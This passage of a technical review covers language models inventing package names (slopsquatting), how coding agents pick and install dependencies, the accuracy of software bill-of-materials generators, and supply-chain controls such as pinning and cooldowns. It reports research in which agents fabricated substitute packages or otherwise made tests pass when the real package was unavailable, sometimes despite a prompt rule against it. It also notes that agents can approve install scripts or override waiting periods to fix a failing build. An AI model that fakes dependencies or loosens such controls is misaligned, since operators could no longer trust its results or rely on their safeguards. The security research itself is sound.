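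Slopsquatting means registering a package name that language models tend to invent. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting".

People were installing the wrong packages long before language models wrote code. *Setup Complete* cites a 2016 experiment by Nikolai Tschacher in which packages with misspelled names were installed 45,334 times in two weeks across the Python, JavaScript and Ruby registries. Some machines probably installed more than one of the packages, so the number of people who made a mistake was lower. Neupane and colleagues later catalogued thousands of confusing names on PyPI and npm. In June 2026, PyPI still recorded nearly 1.8 million monthly downloads of sklearn, a deprecated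 placeholder that people install when they want scikit-learn.

### How often models invent names

The usual baseline for 2024 models is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), in which Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Both figures are shares of package mentions, although Hillah and colleagues quote them as shares of code samples. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of those names were never invented by more than one model.

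Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The paper's November version replaces all the earlier figures:

| Model | Invented share of mentions, earlier versions | Invented share of mentions, corrected | Responses with an invented name, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
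| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of mentions but the lowest share of responses, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the questions.

The earlier versions counted too many names as invented. Churilov compared the names with package lists from 2025, so any package published between then and the test looked invented. Churilov also treated the names in import statements as package names, but the two can differ. A Python program that uses OpenCV, an image library, correctly contains the line `import cv2`, even though the package to install is opencv-python.

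For the November version, Churilov looked up each name on the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and checked whether the package had existed when the model named it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these checks removed 296 of the 1,394 names thought to be invented. Of the 296, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept.

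Churilov's list of import names covers only about 1,157 cases, so rarer mismatches are still counted as invented names. The program that extracted the names could also miss invented ones, because it read only the first package in each pip command and ignored other installers, such as uv.

Churilov concludes that the newer models match the commercial models of 2024, the best of which had a rate of 3.59%. This may be slightly generous, because nobody has corrected the 2024 figures in the same way, and before the correction four of the five newer models were above the old commercial average of 5.2%. The evidence that the gap between open and commercial models has closed is more convincing, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test.

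### Who registers the invented names

An invented name is harmless until someone registers it. An attacker would gain most by registering names that many models invent. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of the 104 are a single edit away from the name of an existing package, so slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap considerably.

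Outsiders can register only some of these names. Four are in an npm namespace that belongs to an organisation. An earlier list contained more than 100 PyPI names, but PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left only 41 of them open.

By 7 November, about six months after the test, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others, so they may include more malware, though researchers and defenders also reserve such names.

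Churilov had accidentally made the list of shared names public on 30 April, so the published names can be compared with those that stayed private. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. In a more careful comparison, which matched the published names with similar ones that four models had invented, people had registered 0 of 87 published names and 2 of the 101 similar names.

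This is weak evidence that publishing invented names is safe. The experiment could have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may have seen the list, since its archive recorded only 20 downloads.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Thirteen are on npm, which now holds the names with placeholder packages that would do no harm if an agent installed them. The ten on PyPI are a bigger concern if anyone can register them again.

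### Ordinary tasks and leading questions

How often a model invents package names depends heavily on the question. In Churilov's test, invented names made up 2.28% to 3.10% of mentions for questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and 4.79% to 5.44% for questions a language model had written.

Hillah and colleagues found no invented imports in 1,134 Python programs that six models wrote for realistic tasks. An early count flagged 24, but all were import names of real packages. The tasks mostly involved well-known libraries, for which models are less likely to invent names.

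The same six models imported nonexistent packages in 244 of 600 programs when the prompts named obscure or made-up libraries. That result is better evidence of whether a model goes along with a user's mistake than of how often it makes its own. In an example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user asked for help with a nonexistent npm package, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it existed. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip.

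Small models that people run on their own computers may do worse, but the evidence is thin. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, wrote 300 prompts by hand and tested mainly one model, Llama 3.1 8B. A checking program rejected suspicious packages and let the model try again once. The program rejected both attempts on 28.7% of the prompts. The rate was 0% to 10% for routine work but 73% for the 30 prompts designed to bait the model. Passing the failures to a larger Llama model fixed only 14 of 85, perhaps because related models make similar mistakes.

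The 28.7% includes names that already existed on PyPI, so it isn't a rate of invention. These made up half of the names that the program flagged, and it rejected them because details such as the number of maintainers looked suspicious. Some may be legitimate.

### From a suggestion to an installation

The models in these studies only wrote answers, but an agent with a shell can also try to install the packages it suggests. If nobody has registered an invented name, the package manager reports an error and installs nothing, and the agent can look for something else. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and may look normal, so no error alerts the agent to its mistake.

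In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, Park found that coding agents invented roughly half as many package names as models without tools. Cursor invented even fewer when it could search the web and current documentation, but it still invented some. Park tested the agents on only ten tasks, chosen because the models had done worst on them. Some improvement was therefore likely even if the tools made no difference, because unusually bad results tend to be less bad when a test is repeated.

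*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rules out unregistered names in installation commands by blocking any text that could not lead to a name on an approved list. This reduced invented names to zero in five models and added at most 0.3 seconds per response. Giving a model information about valid packages is much less effective. In one earlier test, it lowered the rate of invented names from 16.14% to 12.24%. However, an approved list copied from the registry also contains any names that attackers have registered, and a model that can't write an invented name may write the wrong real one.

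A check outside the model has the same limitation. Sharma and colleagues built a program called YUL that looks up each package before an agent can add it to a manifest. In one demonstration, they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without checking the registry. The agent obeyed, but YUL blocked the change.

*Setup Complete* has the best evidence on wrong names that do exist. The researchers put these names into the files of ordinary-looking projects and asked agents to set the projects up. The results therefore measure how often agents notice a wrong name, not how often they invent one. The researchers tested nine combinations of a model and the software that runs it, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot.

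Across 1,080 runs with a misspelled package name, the agents tried to install the misspelled package in 91, or about 8%. Cursor accounted for 46 of those. In 68 of the 91 runs, the agent mentioned the problem, but only after issuing the installation command, when malicious code could already have run.

The agents almost always noticed obvious misspellings, missing them in only 2 of 270 runs. They did worse with names that differed from the real one only in punctuation, such as a hyphen, which they missed in 53 of 270 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 caught all of these in both Claude Code and Copilot, while Cursor caught only 2 of 30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 19 of 30 in Claude Code and 25 of 30 in Copilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

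For dependency confusion, the software seemed to matter more. The test project needed a private package from an internal registry, and that registry also offered a fake version of a common testing tool. Every combination with Claude Code or Copilot caught the problem in all ten runs. The three combinations with Codex and the one with Cursor caught it in 5 of 40 runs in total. Those four also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

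When a program failed and its error message recommended a package that the project's files did not mention, none of the nine combinations installed it in any run. The agents were more likely to follow the project's own instructions.

If a package can't be installed, an agent may write a substitute. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents projects whose tests needed a package that the agents had no legitimate way to get. An agent called SetupX, using the model Qwen3.5 Plus, produced a fake replacement or otherwise made the tests pass in all 16 runs. SetupX still did so in 15 of 24 runs after Matter added a rule against this to the prompt.

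In a separate agent that Matter built, the behaviour did not occur in any of the 16 runs tested with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. The samples are small, but they are a warning for anyone who tests agents without registry access, because passing tests don't prove that the agent had the real package or could do what the package does.

### Invented names that spread through skills

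A package name that a model invents can last much longer once someone saves it in a skill. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered an npm name that 237 GitHub repositories already mentioned, although the package had never existed. Eriksen recounts in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the name had spread through copied skills, one of them translated into Japanese. Aikido traces the name to a single batch of 47 skills that a language model had written.

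Eriksen's package was empty, but it still got a couple of downloads a day. Aikido attributes these to agents following the skills' instructions. Some may have come from programs that automatically copy or scan new npm packages, so the downloads are weaker evidence than the 237 repositories. An operator's agent that used one of these skills could still have installed an attacker's package without its model inventing the name itself.

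Models invent the names of skills too. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models repeated some invented names in an average of up to 7.8 out of 10 attempts, and that models from different families sometimes invented the same names. In an experiment with seven setups, the 500 names most useful to an attacker would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations.

The researchers also published a harmless skill under one such name. Claude Code, running in an isolated environment, recommended the skill. When they told it to install its recommendation, it first searched for the name, which led it to their planted version on GitHub, and then installed that version. This is only one case, and the agent needed an instruction to install.

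### Which packages and versions agents choose

Agents can also pick a real package that nobody expected. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment with no results yet, cites studies suggesting that agents' preferences come from the underlying model. If so, changing the model could change which packages an agent installs even when its documented tools stay the same.

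An agent's habit of looking things up matters a great deal when it chooses package versions. In Sharma and colleagues' Java tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consulted the public registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs and chose an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash consulted it in 14 runs and chose an outdated version in 19. Some of these choices were deliberate, for example because the latest release required a newer version of the programming language.

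Looking up a version doesn't help if the agent rejects the result. When YUL suggested current releases, DeepSeek sometimes treated the message as a possible attack because they were newer than its training data. In one run it treated a real version as doubtful because it "doesn't sound real". YUL still moved Opus to the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated runs, and DeepSeek in 52 of 54.

When a project's files specify a version with a known vulnerability, agents seem to install it routinely. All nine combinations in *Setup Complete* did so in all 270 runs. Opus 4.8 was the only model that named the flaw afterwards, and it did so often. In a smaller test, an instruction to check versions for known flaws raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 2 out of 10 to all 10, so the model had the knowledge but did not normally use it.

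Singla and colleagues found that a safe version was already available for 87% of the vulnerable dependencies that agents added or updated in real projects. Moving to the safe version required a major upgrade, which may break existing code, in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the humans'. The agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while humans introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. Humans may have made many of their changes specifically to fix vulnerabilities, so these totals are not a fair comparison of judgement.

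## What component inventories list and miss

An operator may not be able to predict which packages an agent will pick, but can list the ones that end up on the machine. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is such a list in machine-readable form, usually with each component's name, version and dependencies. Companies mainly use SBOMs to look for known vulnerabilities and licence problems. An agent's testers could also use one to supplement the short list of the agent's tools with a full list of the software those tools rely on. An SBOM's completeness depends mostly on where its entries come from.

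### Where the entries come from

A program that generates SBOMs can take its entries from a manifest, a lockfile, an installed system or a program as it runs.

Manifests are easy to find but are poor sources for component inventories. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* uses the example of gym, OpenAI's Python library for reinforcement learning, which declares 15 packages in a requirements file. Two popular generators, Syft and Trivy, listed only five of them because they ignored every entry that gave a range of versions instead of an exact one. With the same entries in Poetry, a package manager that writes lockfiles, both generators listed 32 packages. None of the fetch server's seven declared packages has an exact version, so a generator that treated its manifest the same way would produce an empty list.

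A lockfile leaves the generator little to work out, but many projects don't have one. Only 23 of the 243 Poetry projects in the same study had a lockfile in their main folder, and the researchers' script created one for 42 of the other 220. (Many of the failed projects use a different build tool, so the projects' own developers could probably have done better.) A lockfile created after the test is also weaker evidence about an agent, because it records what the package manager would install when the lockfile is created, not what was on the machine during the test.

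A generator can also search a disk or a container image for installed packages. This finds packages that nobody declared, if they are still there. For example, the compromised release of Cline installed OpenClaw through an install script. Cline's lockfile would not have listed OpenClaw, but a search of the machine would probably have found it.

An inventory of a running program records the files the program opens or the modules it loads. This kind of inventory comes closest to capturing the code that matters, but it covers only what happened in that run.

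### Precision and recall

Researchers usually judge an SBOM by two numbers:

precision = correct entries ÷ all entries

recall = correct entries ÷ all packages actually present

Suppose a machine has ten packages installed for a tool. The tool needs six of them to run, and its developers need the other four for testing. An SBOM lists the six needed to run the tool, plus two that aren't installed. Its precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 75% and its recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%. If only the packages needed to run the tool count as present, its recall is 6 ÷ 6 = 100%.

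Recall matters more than precision when an inventory is used to find unreviewed code. A false entry wastes some of a reviewer's time, but nobody reviews a package that is missing from the inventory.

### JavaScript and Rust projects

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran Syft, Trivy and a third generator, cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub. They created fresh lockfiles for every project and measured what share of the packages in them each generator listed, which is its recall. They then removed the lockfiles and tried again. The averages per project were:

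| Generator | JavaScript, with lockfiles | Rust, with lockfiles | JavaScript, without | Rust, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% | Empty list | Empty list |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% | Empty list | Empty list |
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% | Nearly complete if installation works | 3.2% |

Syft and Trivy do badly on JavaScript mainly because they leave out development dependencies. In js-framework-benchmark, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the software needs to run and none of the 4,930 that only its developers need. Its recall is therefore 31% if development dependencies are counted and 100% if they aren't. Syft is also inconsistent, leaving out development dependencies for npm but including them for Rust and for Yarn and pnpm, two other JavaScript package managers.

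Whether omitting development dependencies is a mistake depends on the agent. An SBOM for a finished tool server can reasonably leave them out. But a coding agent that sets up a project normally installs them and can then call them from its shell. For an agent working on js-framework-benchmark, Syft's list would omit more than two thirds of the packages. Prado and colleagues argue that both kinds of list are useful and that an SBOM should label each package's role instead of omitting some without notice.

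Other gaps are plain errors. In one project, Trivy dropped a development package called escodegen but kept source-map, which was there only because escodegen needed it. Trivy attached source-map directly to the project, so a reader would take it for a direct dependency. Version 12.0.0 of cdxgen skipped any lockfile in a folder named "examples". That rule and a few similar ones account for all the Rust packages it missed.

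Cdxgen also tries to find code that developers copied into a project by hand. It searches for filenames that look like a name followed by a version number, and gives the matches its lowest confidence score. This search added 786 entries in the JavaScript projects, some of them nonsense, such as "for@license". It would presumably miss a copied file with no version in its name.

The empty lists are the most worrying result for anyone who relies on SBOMs, because Syft and Trivy gave no error or warning. An empty SBOM looks the same as one for software without dependencies. Cdxgen avoids this in JavaScript by installing the project, but in Rust it only reads the manifest and misses even some of the packages declared there.

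### Why another study found perfect results

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* reports that Syft and Trivy listed every package correctly when they had a lockfile. The study covers Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. It excludes JavaScript because the versions of the tools it used returned empty lists for npm's lockfile. Prado and colleagues used slightly newer versions, which return partial lists.

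Both studies count every package in the lockfile, including development dependencies. Syft lists development dependencies for Rust, so it gets a perfect score there in both studies. Its JavaScript score is low because it omits them for npm.

Trivy's results for Rust still conflict. *Reality Check* found 100% accuracy on 1,013 Rust lockfiles, while *Mind the Gap* found 83.85%, and neither paper explains the difference. The results possibly differ because *Reality Check* gave Trivy only the lockfile, while *Mind the Gap* gave it the whole project. Rust's lockfile doesn't mark which packages are for development, so Trivy could leave those out only if it also had the manifest. The two studies also used different versions of Trivy, which might explain the conflict on its own, as might the difference in input.

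### Python and Java projects

Python tools are especially common in agent software, and SBOM generators do poorly on Python projects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, tested six generators on 100 Python projects whose dependencies they had checked by hand. GitHub's generator had the best recall, at 58.50%, followed by cdxgen at 42.96%, while Syft's was 12.39%. GitHub's figure covers only the 36 projects for which its generator produced a usable SBOM, so it isn't an upper limit or a fair comparison with the others.

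Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, compared GitHub's generator with three others on 10,000 popular projects in ten languages, and checked the accuracy of all four on 200 projects in each of three languages. The table gives recall, with precision in brackets:

| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% (33.7%) | 38.2% (46.8%) | 86.7% (88.2%) |
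| Microsoft | 66.4% (44.4%) | 98.4% (79.3%) | 80.3% (87.9%) |
| Trivy | 32.3% (20.3%) | 54.9% (55.7%) | 26.5% (65.1%) |
| Syft | 34.1% (13.2%) | 36.9% (55.7%) | 40.0% (63.8%) |

The JavaScript recall of Syft and Trivy is close to what Prado and colleagues found. Microsoft's generator has a recall of 66.4% for Python in Bhuiyan and colleagues' test but 24.38% in Wang and colleagues', probably because the two groups defined a complete list differently. Bhuiyan and colleagues installed each project in a clean environment and recorded everything that was installed. Wang and colleagues also read the import statements, so their list includes packages that the code uses without declaring. A generator that reads only manifests and lockfiles can't find those packages. This matters for agents because some agent frameworks import others without declaring them, as *ADK Arena* found.

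Wang and colleagues' list itself probably leaves out many transitive dependencies, since it contains only 660 packages for 100 projects, an average of fewer than seven each. A generator that correctly lists the missing dependencies would get a lower precision score when measured against it.

When a direct dependency has no version, GitHub's SBOM generator lists it but omits everything beneath it. Only 29.9% of the Python SBOMs that GitHub produced had a version for every direct dependency. If GitHub had only the fetch server's manifest, its SBOM might list just the seven declared packages. Every transitive dependency that GitHub lists has a version, but only because it leaves out the rest.

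A long list isn't necessarily a complete one either. GitHub listed more Python components than Microsoft's generator did, but fewer of the right ones.

SBOMs also change when the generator changes. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment a year later with newer versions of the same generators. On average, a generator's old and new lists agreed on only about half the packages (47% to 53%, depending on the language). Agreement between different generators averaged roughly 8% to 13% in the original experiment, although scancode, which found almost nothing, pulls that average down. A tester who compares an SBOM from the time of the test with one from deployment should therefore use the same version of the same generator for both. Otherwise, many of the differences will come from the generator rather than the agent's software.

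### Looking up known vulnerabilities

Vulnerability scanners look up each name and version from an SBOM in a database of known flaws. *Reality Check* checked the results by hand for 16 projects, using accurate SBOMs. It confirmed nine of the 113 reported vulnerabilities, so 92.0% of the reports were false alarms. In one Ruby project, ten reports concerned parts of a large library that the project never loads.

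Discarding reports about functions that a project never calls left 42 reports, including all nine confirmed ones. That removed 71 of the 104 false alarms, or 68%, although the paper gives 61.9%. Automating this is hard in most languages because vulnerability databases rarely name the affected functions in machine-readable form. Go's database does, and a similar check there cut 121 reports to 31.

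The sample is small, and a report that is a "false alarm" for one project's code may not be one for an agent. An agent with a shell can import a library and call functions that the project never uses, perhaps on a file that an attacker supplied, so some of the dismissed reports could matter.

Missing or wrong details in an SBOM also lead to wrong vulnerability lookups. Bhuiyan and colleagues found two vulnerabilities for version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a common Python package, but six when they gave no version. GitHub's SBOMs matched the most vulnerabilities in almost every language, but missing versions probably inflated that count.

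Inventories can also list a package under the wrong name, because npm lets developers install one package under another's name. Prado and colleagues found a project that installs @hot-loader/react-dom as react-dom. Cdxgen and Trivy list it as react-dom, so a scanner would look up the wrong package.

### The EU's SBOM requirement

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM for software products they place on the EU market. The SBOM must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format, but it need only cover the product's top-level dependencies. For a product like the fetch server, listing the seven packages in the manifest could be enough. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the SBOM, so an agent's operator may never see it.

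Prado and colleagues warn that manufacturers have no easy way of knowing whether their SBOM is complete. This is a fair concern about how useful SBOMs will be. But a list without any transitive dependencies could still meet the legal minimum, so low recall doesn't necessarily mean a manufacturer has broken the law. An empty list for a product that has dependencies would be harder to defend.

### Dependencies written in prose

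Ordinary generators look for packages in manifests, lockfiles and similar records, but a skill may name what it needs only in its instructions. Jia and colleagues compared their own analyser with several package-based generators and a method based on a language model, using a set of hand-labelled skills. Their analyser outperformed the others on packages, other skills and services. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95 out of a possible 1.

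The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because Jia and colleagues designed both the analyser and the test, and the older generators were not built for this job. But even if someone else had designed the test, a perfect list of packages would still fail it, because such a list would omit every dependency on another skill or a service.

The analyser's output extends existing SBOM formats. It lists each skill as a component with its own identifier and has an entry for a skill's use of a service. According to a discussion among Claude Code users that Jia and colleagues cite, people distribute skills by copying them, and the copy loses the original repository, path and version. An inventory can then list the skill but not which version the agent has. For a service, the inventory has only the reference in the skill's text.

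An inventory of this kind would have helped after the attack on axios in March. About 98% of skills' dependencies on axios are indirect, so searching each skill's own text would have missed nearly all of them.

### Recording what a program opens or loads

*Bomfather* (Srinivasan, Naveen and Naveen, 2025) records every file that a build opens, without using manifests. The program uses eBPF, a Linux feature for observing the operating system from within. It notes each file's path, the process that opened it and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the contents. It then combines all the hashes into one, so a change to any file changes the final hash.

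Srinivasan and colleagues tried the program on a build of the Go 1.21.0 compiler. The build's setup file declared five dependencies, but the program recorded 185,184 file accesses, covering 10,032 Go source files, 979 assembly files and 26 shared libraries. They conclude that real dependencies can be orders of magnitude more complex than an SBOM suggests. But this compares files with packages, and most of the Go files are presumably the compiler's own source code. The 26 shared libraries are better evidence, since a manifest could easily omit them. The paper doesn't report the program's precision or recall.

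For agents, the method would be more useful during a test than during a build. It would record a package that the agent installed, used and deleted within a task, which a later search of the disk would miss. But each record covers only one session, and the agent may choose different packages in the next. The record would also show only that a file was opened, not that the code in it ran.

Another approach is to examine a program's memory. Python, for instance, keeps a table of the modules it has loaded, including any that never existed as files on disk. A module that loads only on unusual input won't appear until that input arrives, and malicious code in the same process could remove its own entry.

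### Inventories of agents

A list of packages doesn't show which agent can use which tool. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads an agent's source code and records its models, prompts, tools and memory, and the links between them. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and pass work to a second agent, which can send email if a person approves. A plain list would contain two agents and two tools. The links show that a request to the research agent could lead to an email, and that someone has to approve it first.

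In 100 projects, AgentFlow found 2,295 components and 1,008 links. A tool from the company Trusera listed 3,615 entries, mostly models, software packages and similar items, but no agents or links. Cisco's tool found 141 components and 22 links. These counts include any incorrect entries, so they show that AgentFlow's inventories are richer but don't measure their accuracy.

The links bring an inventory closer to describing what an agent can do. AgentFlow searched 5,399 projects for agents whose prompts could influence a sensitive tool, such as one that sends data, changes files or runs commands, and flagged 238 projects (4.4%). The researchers checked 100 of the individual reports by hand and confirmed 73. They also found nine missed risks among 100 agents AgentFlow had not flagged.

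AgentFlow works only on Python programs that use one of five frameworks, and it doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. It also doesn't list the dependencies of an agent's tools. An inventory might correctly record that an agent can call the fetch server, but it would not include the server's packages or what they could do. An operator would also need an SBOM for each tool.

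### Why a complete list isn't enough

Even a complete and accurate SBOM lists components without describing their privileges. The Java packages dagger and spring-context would each get one entry, although Rahman and colleagues found no sensitive functions in dagger and many in spring-context. To find out what an agent could do with a package, a tester still has to analyse the code and work out which parts the agent's tools can trigger.

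An SBOM also lists a malicious version as accurately as a clean one. An SBOM generated during the three hours when the compromised versions of axios were available would have given the correct name, version and source. A scanner would not have flagged the package until someone added the attack to a database. Checking a hash against the registry wouldn't have helped, because the registry was distributing the malware. In Prado and colleagues' test, cdxgen recorded hashes for nearly all components, but Syft and Trivy didn't record any.

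Comparing SBOMs from before and after an update works better in some cases. The malicious axios versions added plain-crypto-js, so it would have appeared as a new entry, and a reviewer might have asked why a library for web requests needed it. In the attack on MemOS, the malicious code was in the plugin itself, so the comparison might have shown only a new version number, as with any update. Someone who had tested an agent before such an update would have little reason to test it again.

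SBOMs are most useful after an attack becomes public. An operator who has kept dated SBOMs with exact versions can search them for the bad release and find the affected machines within minutes. This works only if the SBOMs cover the tool servers too. A tool server in the code editor brought LiteLLM onto the FutureSearch engineer's machine, so an SBOM of the engineer's own project would probably not have listed it.

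No study seems to have tested all these methods on the same agent, so the table below is a judgement based on how each one works. "Bundled code" means code that developers copied into a project by hand.

| Entries come from | Undeclared packages | Bundled code | Run-time downloads | Dependencies in prose | Changed remote tools | Malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | No | Only with a filename search | No | No | No | No |
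| Lockfile | No | Only with a filename search | No | No | No | As a new version number |
| Installed system | If still present | Only if recognisable by name | If still present | Once installed | No | As a new version number |
| Running program or build | If it opens or loads them | As files without a package name | If recording continues | If the agent acts on them | No | As a changed hash, if recorded |
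| Skill's text | If the text names them | No | If the text names them | Most of them | Name of the service only | As a new version number, if recorded |
| Agent's source code | No | No | No | Names of skills only | Name of the server only | No |

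## Limiting what dependencies can install and run

An inventory lists packages but doesn't stop them from being installed or run. Operators can set limits at several points, from when a version is chosen to when a package tries to open a file.

### Exact version pins

If the fetch server's manifest pinned the requests package to exactly version 2.32.3, a malicious 2.32.4 could not be installed through that entry. Many security practitioners recommend pinning for this reason, and npm projects have done it more since about 2020.

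Pinning direct dependencies protects less than it seems to. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) replayed npm's choice of versions for a large sample of projects over 12 months and estimated how pinning affected their exposure to malicious updates. In dependency graphs of at least 498 packages, pinning the direct dependencies did not reduce the exposure and could increase it. About 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample had graphs that large. OpenClaw's February release, with 645 packages, also exceeds that size.

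Pinning a direct dependency still lets transitive dependencies change within their own version ranges, and it can increase exposure because of how npm resolves versions. npm shares one copy of a package where it can, but a pin can force it to install a second version, presumably with further dependencies. Pip doesn't install second versions, so this increase may not apply to Python.

A lockfile gives better protection because it also fixes the transitive versions. But it protects only the project that owns it, since a published package can't pass its lockfile on to the people who install it. New versions also enter whenever someone regenerates the file. He et al. estimate that pinning the dependencies of 100 well-chosen packages would cut the average spread of a malicious update through npm by nearly 30%. If npm let packages pass on their entire pinned dependency graph, the reduction could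 reach 75%.

The main drawback is that security fixes also stop arriving automatically. Tools that propose updates help only partly. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that in Java projects with such a tool enabled, 31.0% of fixes arrived more than 90 days after release.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a package manager ignore versions younger than a set age, in the hope that someone finds any malware first. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week. The window was less than a day for at least five of the six compromised packages from Nx to Tensorlake.

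These counts are the best evidence available because nobody seems to have measured how many infections waiting periods have prevented. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, 135 added a waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026. Most set it to seven days. Dependabot now waits three days by default, according to Nesbitt.

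Some malware, like that in event-stream, goes undetected for longer than any reasonable waiting period. An attacker who registers an invented package name and then waits a month also gets past a seven-day limit, because the limit checks only the version's age. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* adds that scanners find malware only if they have rules for the signs it shows, and that no waiting period stops accidental flaws.

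People also disagree about who finds the attacks. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait leave everyone else to take the risk of trying new releases first. A user did notice the attack on LiteLLM, but automated scanners caught the one on axios. Paterson would rather have registries hold every new release in a queue before anyone can install it. The Ruby package server gem.coop already offers a similar 48-hour delay. insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, concedes only that waiting periods are easy to use.

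Waiting also delays security fixes. Dependabot exempts security updates, and npm's changelog lists a warning for cases where the waiting period blocks a fix. But an exemption works only if someone has labelled the release as a fix. The Java study examined 332 fixes whose releases didn't mention a vulnerability, and 271 of them came out before the vulnerability became public. A waiting period would hold these back. Still, a week is short compared with the 90 days that many projects take anyway.

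An operator's rules can also conflict. YUL, the program that Sharma and colleagues built to keep agents on current versions, rejects an exact pin to anything but the latest release. If that release is two days old and the package manager requires releases to be at least seven days old, no exact pin satisfies both rules. An open-ended range does, because YUL accepts any range that includes the latest release, and the package manager can install an older version within it.

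### Install scripts and current defaults

Coding agents mostly install packages with the same commands as people do, so the package manager's defaults matter a great deal:

| Package manager | Waiting period by default | Code that runs at installation |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | None | Blocked unless the project allows it |
| pnpm 11 | 24 hours | Blocked unless the project allows it |
| pip 26.1 | None | Runs for packages that arrive as source code |

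npm and pip both have an optional waiting period. Pip's `--only-binary` option avoids `setup.py` by refusing source packages. Robert compared release dates and found that pnpm had blocked install scripts 18 months before npm did.

Blocking install scripts would have stopped the attacks on Nx, Cline, axios and Tensorlake, unless someone had approved the scripts, but not the one on MemOS.

npm 12 also closes two less obvious routes. Socket reports that attackers had been hiding commands in `binding.gyp`, a file that tells npm how to compile native code. Scanners that looked only for install scripts missed it. The other route was a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository. Its settings could replace the Git program itself, GitHub explains, and so run code even if the user had switched scripts off. npm 12 refuses Git dependencies by default, as well as packages from arbitrary web addresses.

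The drawback is that some legitimate packages don't work until someone approves their scripts. OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* predicts that developers under deadline pressure will start approving everything by reflex. That seems likely, and agents may make it worse. A coding agent can normally edit the manifest that lists the approved scripts, or add to it with a single command, so an agent trying to fix a failed build could approve the script itself. It could also override a waiting period if the package manager allows it, as Ruby's Bundler does with `--cooldown 0`.

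### Approved mirrors

An agent can't get around a rule that its registry enforces if it can't reach any other registry. Some organisations therefore run a mirror, a private registry that supplies only packages they have accepted. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* recommends a mirror that quarantines suspicious releases until they seem safe. Sonatype sells such a product, and there seems to be no independent measurement of how much malware these products stop.

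Linux distributions have worked in a similar way for decades. Fedora reviews packages before publishing them, while a new version on npm or PyPI is available worldwide within seconds. Nesbitt argues that Fedora's reviewers tend to notice a change that adds a disguised install script.

A mirror blocks packages with misspelled or invented names, unless someone accepts them by mistake. It also blocks new malicious versions, but only those its screening catches. A mirror can also preserve malware. Cesarano and colleagues describe an attacker who published a malicious imitation of the Go database package BoltDB. After Go's public mirror stored a copy, the attacker put clean code in the original repository, but the mirror kept supplying the malicious copy for years.

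The main drawbacks of screening are that it takes staff time and leaves some packages unavailable. Security fixes also have to be screened, so they may arrive late. An agent that can't get a package may also write a fake one to make its tests pass, as Matter's experiments showed.

### Permissions for each package

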